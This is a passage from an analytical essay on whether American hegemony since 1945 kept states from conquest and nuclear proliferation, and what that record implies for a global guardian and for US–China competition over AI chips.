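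Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks later applied the argument to the whole period since 1945 in *America Abroad* (2016), which defends a policy they call deep engagement. A review of the book in E-International Relations describes American troops in Western Europe and East Asia as tripwires. An attack on an ally would probably kill Americans, which would make it hard for Washington to stay out.

American troops also gave allies less reason to arm against each other. A state that arms for its own defence can frighten its neighbours into arming too, and all of them may end up less safe. France had good reason to fear a new German army, and in August 1954 its parliament rejected a plan to create one. It accepted West German rearmament that December, after Britain had promised to keep four divisions on the Continent and Washington had renewed its commitment to Europe. American protection also allowed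 Japan to keep its armed forces small for such a rich country, which made it less alarming to the countries it had invaded.

An American promise to defend an ally gives that ally an incentive to cooperate and threatens anyone who might attack it. The peace between France and West Germany owed more to the incentive than to the threat. The threat was aimed at the Soviet Union, so it counts as enforcement by a hegemon only if the United States was also dominant over the Soviet Union.

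Washington also used its alliances to hold allies back. Syngman Rhee in South Korea and Chiang Kai-shek on Taiwan wanted to reunify their countries by force. The defence treaties they signed with the United States in 1953 and 1954 protected them but also made them dependent on American support. Chiang's government agreed not to launch a major attack without American consent. In 2003 President George W. Bush publicly opposed moves by Taiwan's leader to change the island's status, while Washington continued to oppose a Chinese attack.

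### Suez

The clearest example of the United States restraining its allies is the Suez crisis of 1956. In July, Egypt nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal. The British government and French investors had owned most of the company. In October, Britain and France secretly agreed with Israel that Israel would attack Egypt and that they would then intervene, supposedly to separate the two sides. Israel invaded on 29 October, and British aircraft began bombing Egypt two days later. None of the three governments had told President Eisenhower about the plan.

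Britain's weak point was its currency. Traders who feared a devaluation were selling pounds, and the government had promised to keep the pound at $2.80, so it had to buy them with its reserves of gold and dollars. Those reserves were about $2.2 billion at the end of October, and officials thought $2 billion was the least they could safely hold. Egypt had sunk ships in the canal and saboteurs had cut a pipeline in Syria, so Britain would soon need more dollars to buy oil from the Americas.

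Britain could normally have borrowed from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), but it needed American support for a loan, and Washington would not give that support without a ceasefire. On 6 November, as British troops were landing from the sea, the chancellor, Harold Macmillan, told the cabinet that Britain had lost £100 million of its reserves in a week, though the true figure was nearer £30 million. The cabinet accepted a ceasefire that day. France wanted to continue and was less exposed, because it had arranged its own IMF credit in October, but it could not go on without Britain.

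Eisenhower then insisted on withdrawal. His treasury secretary, George Humphrey, held back financial help, and British reserves fell by $279 million in November. On 3 December Britain announced it would leave. A week later the IMF approved $1.3 billion for Britain, with American support. The last British and French troops left before Christmas. Israel withdrew from Sinai in March 1957, after Eisenhower had threatened it with sanctions.

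This was enforcement by almost any standard. Washington withheld something Britain badly needed, and British ministers changed course after discussing the consequences. The Soviet Union had also threatened Britain and France with rockets on 5 November, but British ministers seem to have worried more about the pound. Still, American opposition did not prevent the attack, because the ministers had expected Washington to complain and then acquiesce.

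On 4 November 1956, Soviet tanks moved to crush an uprising in Hungary. The United States protested but did nothing to stop them. It could make Britain and France end their invasion of Egypt that autumn because they depended on American money, but it could not make the nuclear-armed Soviet Union withdraw from Hungary.

### Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and announced its annexation six days later. The UN Security Council demanded that Iraq withdraw, imposed a trade embargo and, in November, authorized force if Iraq had not left by 15 January. Only Cuba and Yemen voted against authorizing force, and Washington soon cut most of its aid to Yemen. An American-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks and then drove them out of Kuwait in four days of ground fighting.

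No other country could have sent half a million troops to the Gulf, so Kuwait's liberation depended on American power. But other governments also wanted Kuwait freed, and the United States collected contributions from them that covered nearly $54 billion of its roughly $61 billion war cost. Most of the money came from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany.

But American power alone was not enough. The Soviet Union had been Iraq's main arms supplier and could have vetoed the resolution. It voted in favor at a time when it was close to collapse and wanted good relations with the West. American interests also mattered. When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, the United States did not try to reverse the invasion, and it later helped Iraq in the eight-year war that followed. A would-be conqueror would learn from both cases that the United States might reverse a conquest if it cared enough about the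 victim and no other great power objected.

### The Cold War without a hegemon

American dominance can't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not fight each other, because neither dominated the other. Rosemary Kelanic makes this objection to Brooks and Wohlforth's *America Abroad* in Jervis, Jentleson and colleagues' *Roundtable 10-11* (2018). The book dates American pre-eminence from the Second World War, whereas most scholars date it from the Soviet collapse. Kelanic points out that if the United States was peerless throughout the Cold War, a much weaker Soviet Union still caused it serious trouble. That precedent would weaken the case for expecting an American lead over China to keep the peace.

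The historian John Lewis Gaddis, who popularized the term in *The Long Peace* (1986), explained the peace without relying on a hegemon. He thought a world with two great powers was simpler to manage than one with many, because each side knew whom it had to watch and could lose an ally without upsetting the balance of power. Nuclear weapons made leaders far more cautious. From the early 1960s satellites let each side count the other's missiles, which made a surprise attack harder to prepare. The superpowers also came to observe unwritten rules, such as leaving each other's sphere of influence alone and avoiding direct combat. The American response to Hungary fits the first rule, and the silence about Soviet pilots in Korea fits the second.

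On this account, the peace was closer to Axelrod's repeated game than to hegemony. It therefore counts as free cooperation, although the term fits awkwardly because each side aimed thousands of warheads at the other.

Nuclear deterrence also has problems as an explanation for the peace. The great powers went almost 40 years without fighting each other after 1815, and those in Europe went 43 years after 1871, all without nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states have also fought on a smaller scale, as China and the Soviet Union did on their border in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999. Mueller (2020) attributes the peace to a growing aversion to war and doubts that either American power or nuclear weapons were needed. His view is hard to test for the superpowers, since their leaders remembered two world wars and also feared nuclear weapons. But the crises over Berlin and Cuba were serious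 enough that aversion to war alone seems a weak safeguard, and fear of nuclear war was probably a major reason they did not lead to war.

Hegemony explains the peace within each bloc better than the peace between them. American protection made it easier for France and West Germany to trust each other, although shared institutions, democracy and trade might eventually have built that trust without it. The Soviet Union played a similar role in Eastern Europe, where Hungary and Romania were bitterly divided over Transylvania but were not free to fight over it.

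### The norm against conquest

Conquest declined far beyond the two blocs. Mark Zacher, in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), found that about 80% of the territorial wars fought between 1648 and 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with about 30% of those since. He argued that governments had come to accept that they should not move borders by force. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, in *The Internationalists* (2017), traced the change to the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which most of the world's governments renounced war as an instrument of policy. By their count, a state's yearly chance of losing territory to conquest fell from 1.33% before the pact (about once in 75 years) to 0.17% after 1948 (about once in 590 years).

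In their account, the pact worked by reducing what a state could gain from conquest. Before 1928 other states recognized a conqueror's title to the land it took. Afterwards they increasingly refused, which made the land harder to sell, borrow against or trade from. In 1932 the United States announced that it would not recognize Japan's seizure of Manchuria, and most other governments followed. But nobody forced Japan out, and for more than a decade the new rule did little to restrain Japan, Italy and Germany. They gave up what they had taken only after they were defeated in a world war.

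The change in the figures follows the Allied victory much more closely than it follows the pact, which is a serious problem for treating the norm as an alternative to power. But the victors could have kept far more territory than they did. The Soviet Union annexed a good deal, but the United States permanently took very little, so the norm may have restrained its strongest backer to some extent.

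The best evidence that the norm against conquest does not depend on American enforcement comes from Africa. In 1964 most members of the Organization of African Unity promised to respect the borders that existed when they became independent. Many of those borders divided peoples and made little economic sense, so almost every government could have claimed land from a neighbour, but each also had land to lose. The United States played little part in the agreement, and African governments have kept it in their own interest, with a few exceptions, including Somalia's attack on Ethiopia in 1977. But these have been weak states, many of which would have struggled to conquer anyone.

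The norm is also narrower than the totals suggest. Dan Altman (2020) found that attempts to conquer whole countries became rare after 1945, but states continued to seize small pieces of territory, often places with few people or soldiers, hoping the victim would not fight to get them back. States that take so little may be trying to avoid a military response more than moral disapproval.

### Whether peace follows American activity

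If American power causes peace, there should be more peace when and where the United States is more active. The political scientist Christopher Fettweis doubts that American power is the cause. In the abstract of *Unipolarity, Hegemony, and the New Peace* (2017), on his Tulane University page, he calls the foundations of the hegemonic explanation "rather thin" and concludes that the peace can probably continue without American dominance.

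Conflicts between states became less common in the 1990s, even though the United States cut its military spending by about a quarter in real terms and brought home most of its troops from Europe. A defender of hegemony can reasonably answer that peace depended on the American lead over other powers, which grew because the Soviet Union had disappeared. But then the amount of American effort mattered less than supporters of deep engagement suppose.

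Comparing regions doesn't settle the question either. After American troops left Somalia in 1994, the United States largely stayed out of African wars. Ethiopia and Eritrea fought a war from 1998 to 2000 that killed tens of thousands of soldiers, and armies from several countries fought in Congo. But the Middle East, where the United States has been most active, has hardly been more peaceful. The United States may get involved in places that are already violent, so violence in the Middle East is not good evidence that American involvement fails.

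The United States also starts wars, and Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* argues that its dominance is part of the reason. Monteiro agrees with Wohlforth that a world with one great power cannot have a great-power war, but thinks other kinds of war become more likely. During the Cold War, a small state at odds with Washington could look to Moscow for protection. The resulting confrontation was dangerous, so both superpowers had reason to contain it. With only one great power, the small state has no protector. It may try to build up its own forces, perhaps including nuclear weapons, because it cannot be sure the United States will leave it alone. Washington then has a reason to attack before the small state succeeds.

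This can happen even if the dominant power only wants to preserve the existing order. If it wants to change that order, the danger to its opponents is greater. If it withdraws, regional powers may fight each other instead. Monteiro developed the theory at length in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014). In the earlier article he supported it with a count of the years that great powers spent at war, in which each great power contributes one "great-power year" for every calendar year:

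| Period | Great-power years | Years at war | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several great powers, 1816–1945 | 791 | 143 | 18% |
| Two great powers, 1946–1989 | 88 | 14 | 16% |
| One great power, 1990–2011 | 22 | 13 | 59% |

The jump from 16% to 59% exaggerates the change, because the Soviet Union fought few wars between states and brings down the Cold War average. The United States alone was at war for about 13 of those 44 years (roughly 30%), in Korea and Vietnam, so the share of years it spent at war about doubled. The later period is also short, and the war in Afghanistan accounts for most of its years at war. But *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention* (Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft, 2025) uses a much broader data set of American interventions and also finds that they became more frequent after 1990.

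Defenders of American engagement reply that the 2003 invasion of Iraq was an aberration, and that it caused about two-thirds of US casualties in all American wars from 1990 to 2010. Kelanic thinks the Soviet collapse made such a mistake possible. In her view, Moscow would never have tolerated an American occupation of a major oil producer so close to Soviet territory, and Washington would not have tried. If she is right, the Cold War rivalry, though very dangerous, restrained the United States in a way that nothing did afterwards.

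### Ukraine

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, invaded the rest of the country in February 2022 and declared four more regions annexed that September. By the end of 2025 it occupied about a fifth of Ukraine. The war is the most serious challenge to the norm against conquest since Iraq invaded Kuwait, and no coalition has driven Russia out as one drove out Iraq.

Nuclear deterrence best explains the difference. The United States and its allies sent Ukraine weapons and money but refused to send troops or enforce a no-fly zone because they did not want to fight a nuclear-armed Russia. Deterrence therefore helped prevent a war between great powers, while making it safer for one of them to attack a neighbour that had no nuclear weapons and no ally bound to defend it.

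The war also gives some support to the claim that American guarantees protect the states that have them. Russia has attacked Georgia and Ukraine, which were outside NATO, but has not invaded Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania, which are much smaller than Ukraine and joined NATO in 2004. Russia may just have wanted Ukraine more. However, Finland and Sweden gave up long traditions of staying out of military alliances and joined NATO after the invasion, so their governments evidently thought the guarantee was worth having.

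American threats were much less effective on behalf of Ukraine, which had no American defense guarantee. Washington warned Moscow of severe sanctions, but Russia invaded in 2022 anyway, and Western governments then froze about $300 billion of its reserves. Britain had given way at Suez over a far smaller sum because it needed American help to recover. Russia could still sell oil to China and India, large customers that did not join the sanctions.

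The norm did not deter Russia either, but it did influence how other governments responded. In March 2022, 141 of them voted in the UN General Assembly to demand that Russia withdraw, and very few have recognized the annexations. In February 2025, when the United States joined Russia in voting against a European-backed resolution on the war, only 93 governments voted for it. Weariness with the war probably explains part of the drop in support, but the timing suggests that American sponsorship had mattered.

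In November 2025 the United States circulated a draft peace plan under which it would have recognized Crimea and two other Ukrainian regions as Russian in practice. European governments, which by then supplied most of Ukraine's aid, objected that borders must not be changed by force. Withholding recognition will not return Ukraine's land. But if European governments persuade most other states to withhold it even after the United States has granted it, that will be good evidence that the norm against conquest can survive without its most powerful supporter.

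## Whether a hegemon's record is evidence for a guardian

The United States did some of the restraining in all three cases, though seldom alone. Supporters of a guardian and supporters of limited hegemony can both cite that record, but it is weaker evidence for a guardian, which would lack some of the features that made American power tolerable to other states.

### How a hegemon differs from a guardian

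| Property | The United States since 1945 | A guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Strong over dependent allies, weak over nuclear-armed rivals | Everyone |
| Power over itself | Self-restraint and domestic law | The same, if the guardian is a state |
| Impartiality | Often favoured friends | Hoped for, but not part of the definition |
| Accountability | To American voters; other states can only withhold cooperation | None that those it governs can enforce |
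| Removal | Voters can replace its leaders, and rivals can outgrow it | Those it governs cannot remove it |

A guardian separate from all states would need forces able to defeat the strongest of them, and then nobody could stop it. Whether or not it was separate, its restraint would depend on itself, as American restraint largely has.

In Article VI of the NPT, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. In Craig and colleagues' roundtable, Sauer describes disarmament as the condition on which other states gave up the bomb, and points out that about 12,000 nuclear weapons remain more than fifty years later. This slightly overstates the promise, which was to negotiate. Washington and Moscow did negotiate, and the American stockpile is nearly 90% smaller than at its peak in 1967. But they made most of the cuts after the Cold War, when they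 had less use for the weapons. No state could order them to cut sooner in the way that Washington could order Taiwan to shut down a reactor.

The United States has kept its own nuclear weapons, and this seems to have done little damage to the treaty so far. Gibbons found little evidence that promises of disarmament affected whether states accepted the nonproliferation rules, so Miller questions her advice that the nuclear powers should disarm further. She replies that demands for disarmament have grown since the Cold War and led to a 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. She may be right about the future, but so far a hegemon has been able to enforce a rule it does not follow.

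American favours to Israel, Pakistan and India did more visible harm to nonproliferation, and some of it spread beyond the state that Washington excused. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said that in the mid-1970s the CIA asked the Netherlands not to act against Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had stolen designs for uranium centrifuges from his Dutch employer. Khan used them in Pakistan's weapons programme and later supplied North Korea, Iran and Libya. If Lubbers is right, the request may have been more a misjudgement than a favour, since the CIA apparently wanted to see what watching Khan would reveal. In the 1980s the Reagan administration also overlooked many of Iraq's nuclear-related purchases while Iraq was fighting Iran.

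Twenty years later the United States invaded Iraq on the ground that Iraq had forbidden weapons. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The invasion began on 20 March. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Jentleson (2023) contrasts the invasion with the war over Kuwait, which the Security Council had authorized.

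The Iraq war is the closest the United States has come to acting as a guardian against a suspected nuclear danger, because it judged the threat itself and overrode everyone who disagreed. Other governments could still refuse to help. France and Germany opposed the war, and Turkey's parliament did not approve the use of Turkish territory to invade Iraq from the north. Hendrickson and Tucker argued in *The Sources of American Legitimacy* (2004) that fighting without a legal basis or the backing of traditional allies had badly damaged American credibility. An article in Boston Review said that allies were looking for ways to constrain American power, and that Iran and North Korea had become more interested in deterring an American attack.

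These costs came too late to prevent the invasion. American voters gave the opposition control of Congress in 2006, partly because of Iraq, but Iraqis had no vote in that election. Accountability is weaker still over nuclear weapons, and here a hegemon differs less from a guardian than it appears to. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* examines whether any democratic process could control decisions about weapons that could kill millions within minutes. A president can order a nuclear strike without asking Congress, and voters who survived could judge the order only afterwards.

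### The argument for a guardian

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past restraint needed a power superior to the states it restrained.
2. That power was partial, and it is fading.
3. Future dangers will need restraint at least as strong.
4. The world therefore needs a more complete and lasting guardian.

Past restraint among states did depend partly on American enforcement. American threats probably prevented three or four nuclear arsenals directly and perhaps a few more indirectly, and American pressure explains much of the timing of the Montreal Protocol. But the United States and the Soviet Union, the two most dangerous states of the period, were under no higher authority. The record therefore includes several cases of a strong state restraining weaker ones, but none of an authority restraining the strongest state, which a guardian would have to do.

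American power was certainly partial and has probably declined, but it needs replacing only where restraint still depends on it. The ozone treaty's trade ban would survive an American exit, whereas South Korea might well build nuclear weapons if it permanently lost American protection.

The premise about future dangers is essentially Bostrom's hypothesis, and the record cannot confirm it. "At least as strong" could also mean either heavier penalties or fewer failures. The world has lived with nine nuclear-armed states, so nonproliferation could fail several times without ending civilization. A single failure could end it if a technology allowed any one state to destroy everyone.

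An invented example shows when a guardian would be worth its own dangers. Suppose that each of 200 states has the same small chance every year of causing a global catastrophe. A guardian would reduce that chance by 99%, but would itself have a 0.2% chance each year of causing an equal catastrophe, through error or abuse. The chances of at least one catastrophe in 50 years would be:

| Yearly chance for each state | Without a guardian | With a guardian |
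|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 63% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 0.0001% | 1% | 9.5% |

If states are as dangerous as in the top row, even a rather bad guardian is far better than none. In the bottom row, nearly all the danger comes from the guardian. Past restraint cannot show which row a new technology will put us in, though supporters of a guardian may be right to expect one near the top. Past restraint also provides little evidence about the 0.2%, because the United States has never had the power over everyone that would make a guardian's mistakes so dangerous.

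Even someone who accepts all three premises has to show why "some enforcement helped" implies "total authority is required". The record gives some support to wider enforcement, since the states that Washington excused went on to build bombs. It also supports enforcement that states can rely on, because South Korea began a weapons programme after American troops left. Neither finding requires an authority that nobody can remove, and the ozone treaty's trade ban works without one. A supporter of a guardian must also argue that such arrangements would fail against the particular danger. Bostrom argues this for weapons that reward whoever strikes first, but he relies mainly on the nature of those weapons rather than the history of American power.

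### Dahl's doubts about guardians

The political theorist Robert Dahl rejected guardianship even for nuclear policy, where he thought the case for it was strongest. Foreign Policy in Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* gives his definition of guardianship as the view that only a small minority of citizens is qualified to govern. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile under military rule, Dahl (1985) asked whether the complexity of nuclear policy justified handing it to such a minority. He thought guardians would need sound moral judgement, technical knowledge and virtue, meaning the will to pursue the public good.

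Dahl doubted that experts were reliable even on technical matters. American planners decided to put several warheads on each missile, and critics objected that the Soviet Union would do the same. The Soviet Union did, and arms control became harder. The Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single warheads. As late as 1982, the American missile-attack warning centre had no dependable emergency power supply.

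Experts can't settle many of the hardest choices. Dahl imagines one strategy that has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if it failed, almost all Americans would die. Another strategy is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of Americans. A physicist can help estimate the deaths, but has no special authority on which gamble to take.

Dahl's objection about virtue applies most directly to a guardian. Citizens of a democracy can take back the authority they delegate, but people living under guardians have given theirs up permanently, and Dahl says their only recourse is revolution. A global guardian able to stop any actor could presumably stop a revolution too.

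Dahl was criticizing rule over a whole society, so his argument may apply less to a global guardian that only prevents catastrophes. Such a guardian would need to know less, but it would still have to decide what counts as a catastrophe and how likely one is. In 2003 the United States had to judge a fairly narrow question about Iraqi weapons and got the answer wrong. As secretary of state in the 1990s, Madeleine Albright had justified American use of force by claiming that "We see further into the future", according to an essay in Foreign Affairs (2008).

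Dahl also argued that people who can make mistakes can learn from them. This is a good reason to prefer democracy for most purposes, but it is weak when the first mistake would kill everyone. His argument makes a guardian look dangerous, but it doesn't prove that every alternative is safer.

### Why other states accepted American leadership

A state that wins a great war can dominate the others, abandon them, or build institutions that make its advantage last. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, argues that the United States mostly chose institutions after 1945. Weaker states feared domination and abandonment. The United States eased those fears by accepting some limits on how it used its power, and in return the weaker states accepted an order that suited it. Harvard Magazine's *Self-Binding* (2004) says the choice also reflected American experience with economic regulation during the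 New Deal, so another dominant state might have chosen differently.

Ikenberry compares such an order to a constitution because it limits "the returns to power". The loser of an election can accept defeat if the winner cannot use office to ruin them. Similarly, a small state can accept a powerful partner if it expects to keep some say.

A hegemon has a selfish reason to accept limits if it expects its lead to end. Suppose its lead will last 10 years. If it dominated other states, it would gain 10 units a year during that time and nothing afterwards, for a total of 100. If it accepted limits, it would gain only 6 a year, but the institutions it built would bring it 5 a year for the following 20 years, for a total of 160. If its lead were permanent, domination would bring 300 over the same 30 years and restraint only 180. The first hegemon benefits from restraint because it will one day need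 the goodwill of other states, a reason that would not apply to a guardian that nobody can remove.

Ikenberry expects a larger lead to produce more institutions, since a stronger state has more to offer and weaker ones have more to fear. His reasoning may hold for leads that people expect to shrink. But after the Soviet collapse left it without a rival, the United States rejected several major agreements, including the International Criminal Court, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the ban on landmines. Jentleson attributes this partly to a declining need for cooperation and partly to domestic politics. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's account of the problem but doubts that institutions bind the leading state. The invasion of Iraq, soon after Ikenberry's book appeared, supports that doubt, although NATO survived the quarrel over it.

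David Lake gives a related explanation in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2011), in which authority between states rests on an exchange. A dominant state supplies order, and subordinate states treat its commands as legitimate as long as they value that order more than the freedom they give up. There is some statistical support for this in Lake's *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007), which found that subordinate states spend significantly less of their income on defence. A government that feared its protector would probably not spend less, but one that merely wanted someone else to pay might, so low spending is clearer evidence of dependence than of consent.

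American leadership was legitimate in some places and resented in others. In *How to Run an Empire*, a set of slides for a talk, Lake (2020) contrasts Konrad Adenauer with Adolfo Díaz, who was twice president of Nicaragua between 1911 and 1929. Both worked with Washington because it helped them get policies they wanted. Adenauer had enough supporters to win free elections, while Díaz had so few that he needed American marines to stay in power. Lake argues that where the group allied with the dominant state is small, it has to rule undemocratically, and people see the foreign power as illegitimate. In a later book, *Indirect Rule*, he counts anti-Americanism among the results.

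The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that even a well-behaved hegemon wrongs the states beneath it. In his account, one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not it does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit applies this to whole peoples and says that neither another state nor an international agency should dominate them. On this view, a guardian would dominate everyone by design, and having the United Nations run it instead of the United States would not help unless the people it governed could control it.

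Pettit limits the claim to states that represent their people. *The Domination of States* objects that dominating any state also dominates the people who live in it, because it takes away their power to decide how they are governed. If that is right, Saddam Hussein's dictatorship did not make it acceptable for the United States to dominate Iraq. Whichever view is right, a supporter of a guardian can reply that extinction is worse than domination. But that reply works only if people need the guardian to survive, which is the point in dispute.

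### The argument for limited hegemony

The rival conclusion rests on premises of its own:

1. American hegemony, together with other causes, restrained states well enough for the world to survive.
2. The gaps it left were tolerable.
3. Those gaps gave other states room to refuse, bargain and correct mistakes.
4. A limited hegemon is therefore enough.

The claim about survival is obviously true, but hegemony was only part of the reason. Argentina and Brazil inspected each other's nuclear sites on their own initiative, and Moscow restrained its own allies. Without those other causes, a limited hegemon might not have been enough.

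It is hard to judge whether the gaps were tolerable, because only survivors can look back on the record. By one estimate, the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. If so, the system was terrible even though it survived. Some gaps also grew. Washington tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme, and Khan's network then spread its technology to three more countries. These problems don't make a guardian the right answer, but they do make it too generous to say that the system worked.

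The best evidence that American hegemony was limited is that other states could resist it. The other members of the ozone treaty granted Washington smaller methyl bromide exemptions than it asked for. Egypt refused stricter nuclear inspections and kept its American aid. Turkey stayed out of the Iraq invasion. Under a guardian, states could refuse only where the guardian allowed it.

But if states can refuse a hegemon, they can also refuse it for bad reasons. The independence that let France oppose the Iraq war had earlier let it build a nuclear bomb against American wishes. Nobody has designed an authority that others can correct when it is wrong but that can still overrule them when it is right. A partial guardian favours being correctable and accepts that some states will defy it. That is sensible when each defiance does limited damage, as one more nuclear-armed state usually has so far,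 but very bad when a single defiance would be fatal.

The order that gave stronger states their freedom also harmed weak ones. Jentleson lists the American interventions in the Dominican Republic in 1965 and Grenada in 1983 among those that Washington decided on alone, with claims of self-defence that were stretched at best. Neither country could do much to stop them. Supporters of limited hegemony tend to describe bargaining between Washington and its larger allies, where the terms were most generous. The arrangement may be defensible overall even though it treated Nicaraguans much worse than Germans.

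### Four years with one nuclear power

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons. If dominance naturally leads to guardianship, it should have happened then.

The American government's first plan was to share control of atomic energy. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal produced a report in March 1946. It proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb, leaving safe uses to individual countries. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that a government that seized those on its soil would alert everyone else, and its rivals would still have plants on theirs. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and cooperative security measures instead of immediate punishment.

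Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American plan, changed this. He told the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Baruch wanted violators to face certain punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end of a series of stages, once international control was working.

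On paper, this plan was closer to a guardian than anything a great power has proposed since, because the authority would eventually have had power over its sponsor, the United States. But the authority would have depended on its members' armies, and no combination of them could easily have punished the United States.

Moscow answered within a week that all states should first ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks, with controls to follow. Either order left one side exposed. If the Soviet Union had admitted inspectors first and the United States had then kept its bombs, the Soviet Union would have lost its secrecy and its chance of an arsenal. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first and the Soviet Union had then blocked inspection, the United States would have given up its monopoly for nothing. An authority able to enforce the deal on both sides would have solved the problem,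 but the deal was meant to create that authority.

The Soviet government also had reason to think that the United States would control a system without a veto, since most UN members then sided with Washington. The commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further in the Security Council. By then Stalin's own bomb project was well under way. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* says the haggling continued until the Soviet test of August 1949 ended the chance of a central authority. The IAEA, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed.

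It is unclear how much Baruch's changes mattered. The milder original plan might have made negotiation easier, but Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb anyway. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) reviewed the period from 1944 to 1951 and found that radical schemes for control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, though that support can be tenuous and cynical. They also found that policymakers seemed to muddle through more than follow a grand strategy. The plan's failure is therefore some evidence that rivals cannot easily agree to create a guardian, but weaker evidence that they never could, because it is unclear how hard either government tried.

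The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the American atomic monopoly to compel agreement. He first wrote about the bomb in August 1945, days after the destruction of Nagasaki. According to the editor's introduction to Russell's *The Bomb and Civilization*, he considered in that piece a world government founded by consent, then one imposed by the United States by force. He dismissed both and ended by hoping that one power would emerge from the next world war strong enough to establish "a peaceful hegemony" over the rest. On 1 September, according to a chronology from the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, he told a correspondent that preventive war was the only way to save the world, but that he would never advocate it.

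Russell soon came close to doing so. From that autumn he argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to join an international authority and be ready to fight if it refused. The Spectator (1947) reported a lecture in which he dismissed resolutions against the bomb as "futile" and called for a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. Perkins (1994) distinguishes this position from unconditional support for preventive war. Russell hoped the threat would make the war unnecessary. The distinction is real, but someone who makes such a threat has to accept the consequences if it fails. In a letter of May 1948 Russell accepted that the Soviet army might overrun western Europe, and still thought the war would be worthwhile.

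His reasoning is easier to understand with numbers, which are again invented. Suppose that a war against a Soviet Union without nuclear weapons would kill 20 million people, that a later war between two nuclear powers would kill 500 million, and that Moscow had a 50% chance of giving in to the threat. Making the threat would lead to 10 million deaths on average. That would be better than waiting if the chance of the later war was more than 2%, and in the 1940s many sensible people thought the chance was much higher. But Dahl thought nobody was an expert on this kind of gamble. The calculation also holds only if victory would remove the danger. The winners would have had to govern a hostile, continent-sized country and threaten the next state that came close to a bomb, possibly forever.

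No American government adopted Russell's proposal, partly because the nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had parts for about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and it had sent most of its wartime army home. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned nuclear attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a 30–40% fall in Soviet industrial capacity, but it did not expect the attack alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or to seriously weaken the Soviet army's ability to advance into western Europe.

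Washington also misjudged how long its nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Because Washington expected about four more years of monopoly, it had little reason to start a war at once.

American leaders also had moral and political objections to preventive war, and their voters did not want another war. These objections may have been enough to hold them back, but the war would also have been long, costly and uncertain, so we can't tell whether they would have refrained if it had been easy. The case therefore doesn't show that a state with the power to rule the world would choose not to. Nor does it refute the view that imposing control early would have been wise, because the arms race that followed could have ended in disaster. It does show that a state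 can hold the most destructive weapon without being able to stop everyone else. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons and could have destroyed the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union had a nuclear arsenal too.

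## Whether the record carries over to AI in a world of several powers

The United States again leads in a powerful new technology and again has one serious rival. American pressure could keep other countries from dangerous uses of AI only if the conditions that made it work in the past still exist. The record suggests six such conditions.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
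| A wide lead over the state to be restrained | Britain at Suez | The Soviet Union in Hungary |
| A stronger wish to restrain than to race or do favours | West Germany | Pakistan after 1979 |
| A supply that the hegemon could cut off | Reactor fuel for Taiwan | Uranium for France, which had its own mines |
| Breaches that others could see | Taiwan's secret plant, thanks to an informant | Illegal CFC-11 in China, for about five years |
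| Benefits to trade for compliance | American troops in South Korea | North Korea, which had little to lose |
| Leaks that the world could survive | Nine nuclear-armed states, so far | No case yet |

Washington did not always need all six. It learned of South Korea's weapons programme more than two years late, but could still act in time because South Korea depended heavily on the United States and plutonium takes years to produce.

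### A wide lead in chips and a narrow one in models

AI companies train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialized chips, so computing capacity, or compute, is the nearest thing in AI to a count of warheads. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

By this measure the American lead is very wide. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's newest chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so Nvidia's output will provide roughly 25 times as much compute. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, largely because American export controls restrict China's access to the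 machines that print the densest chips.

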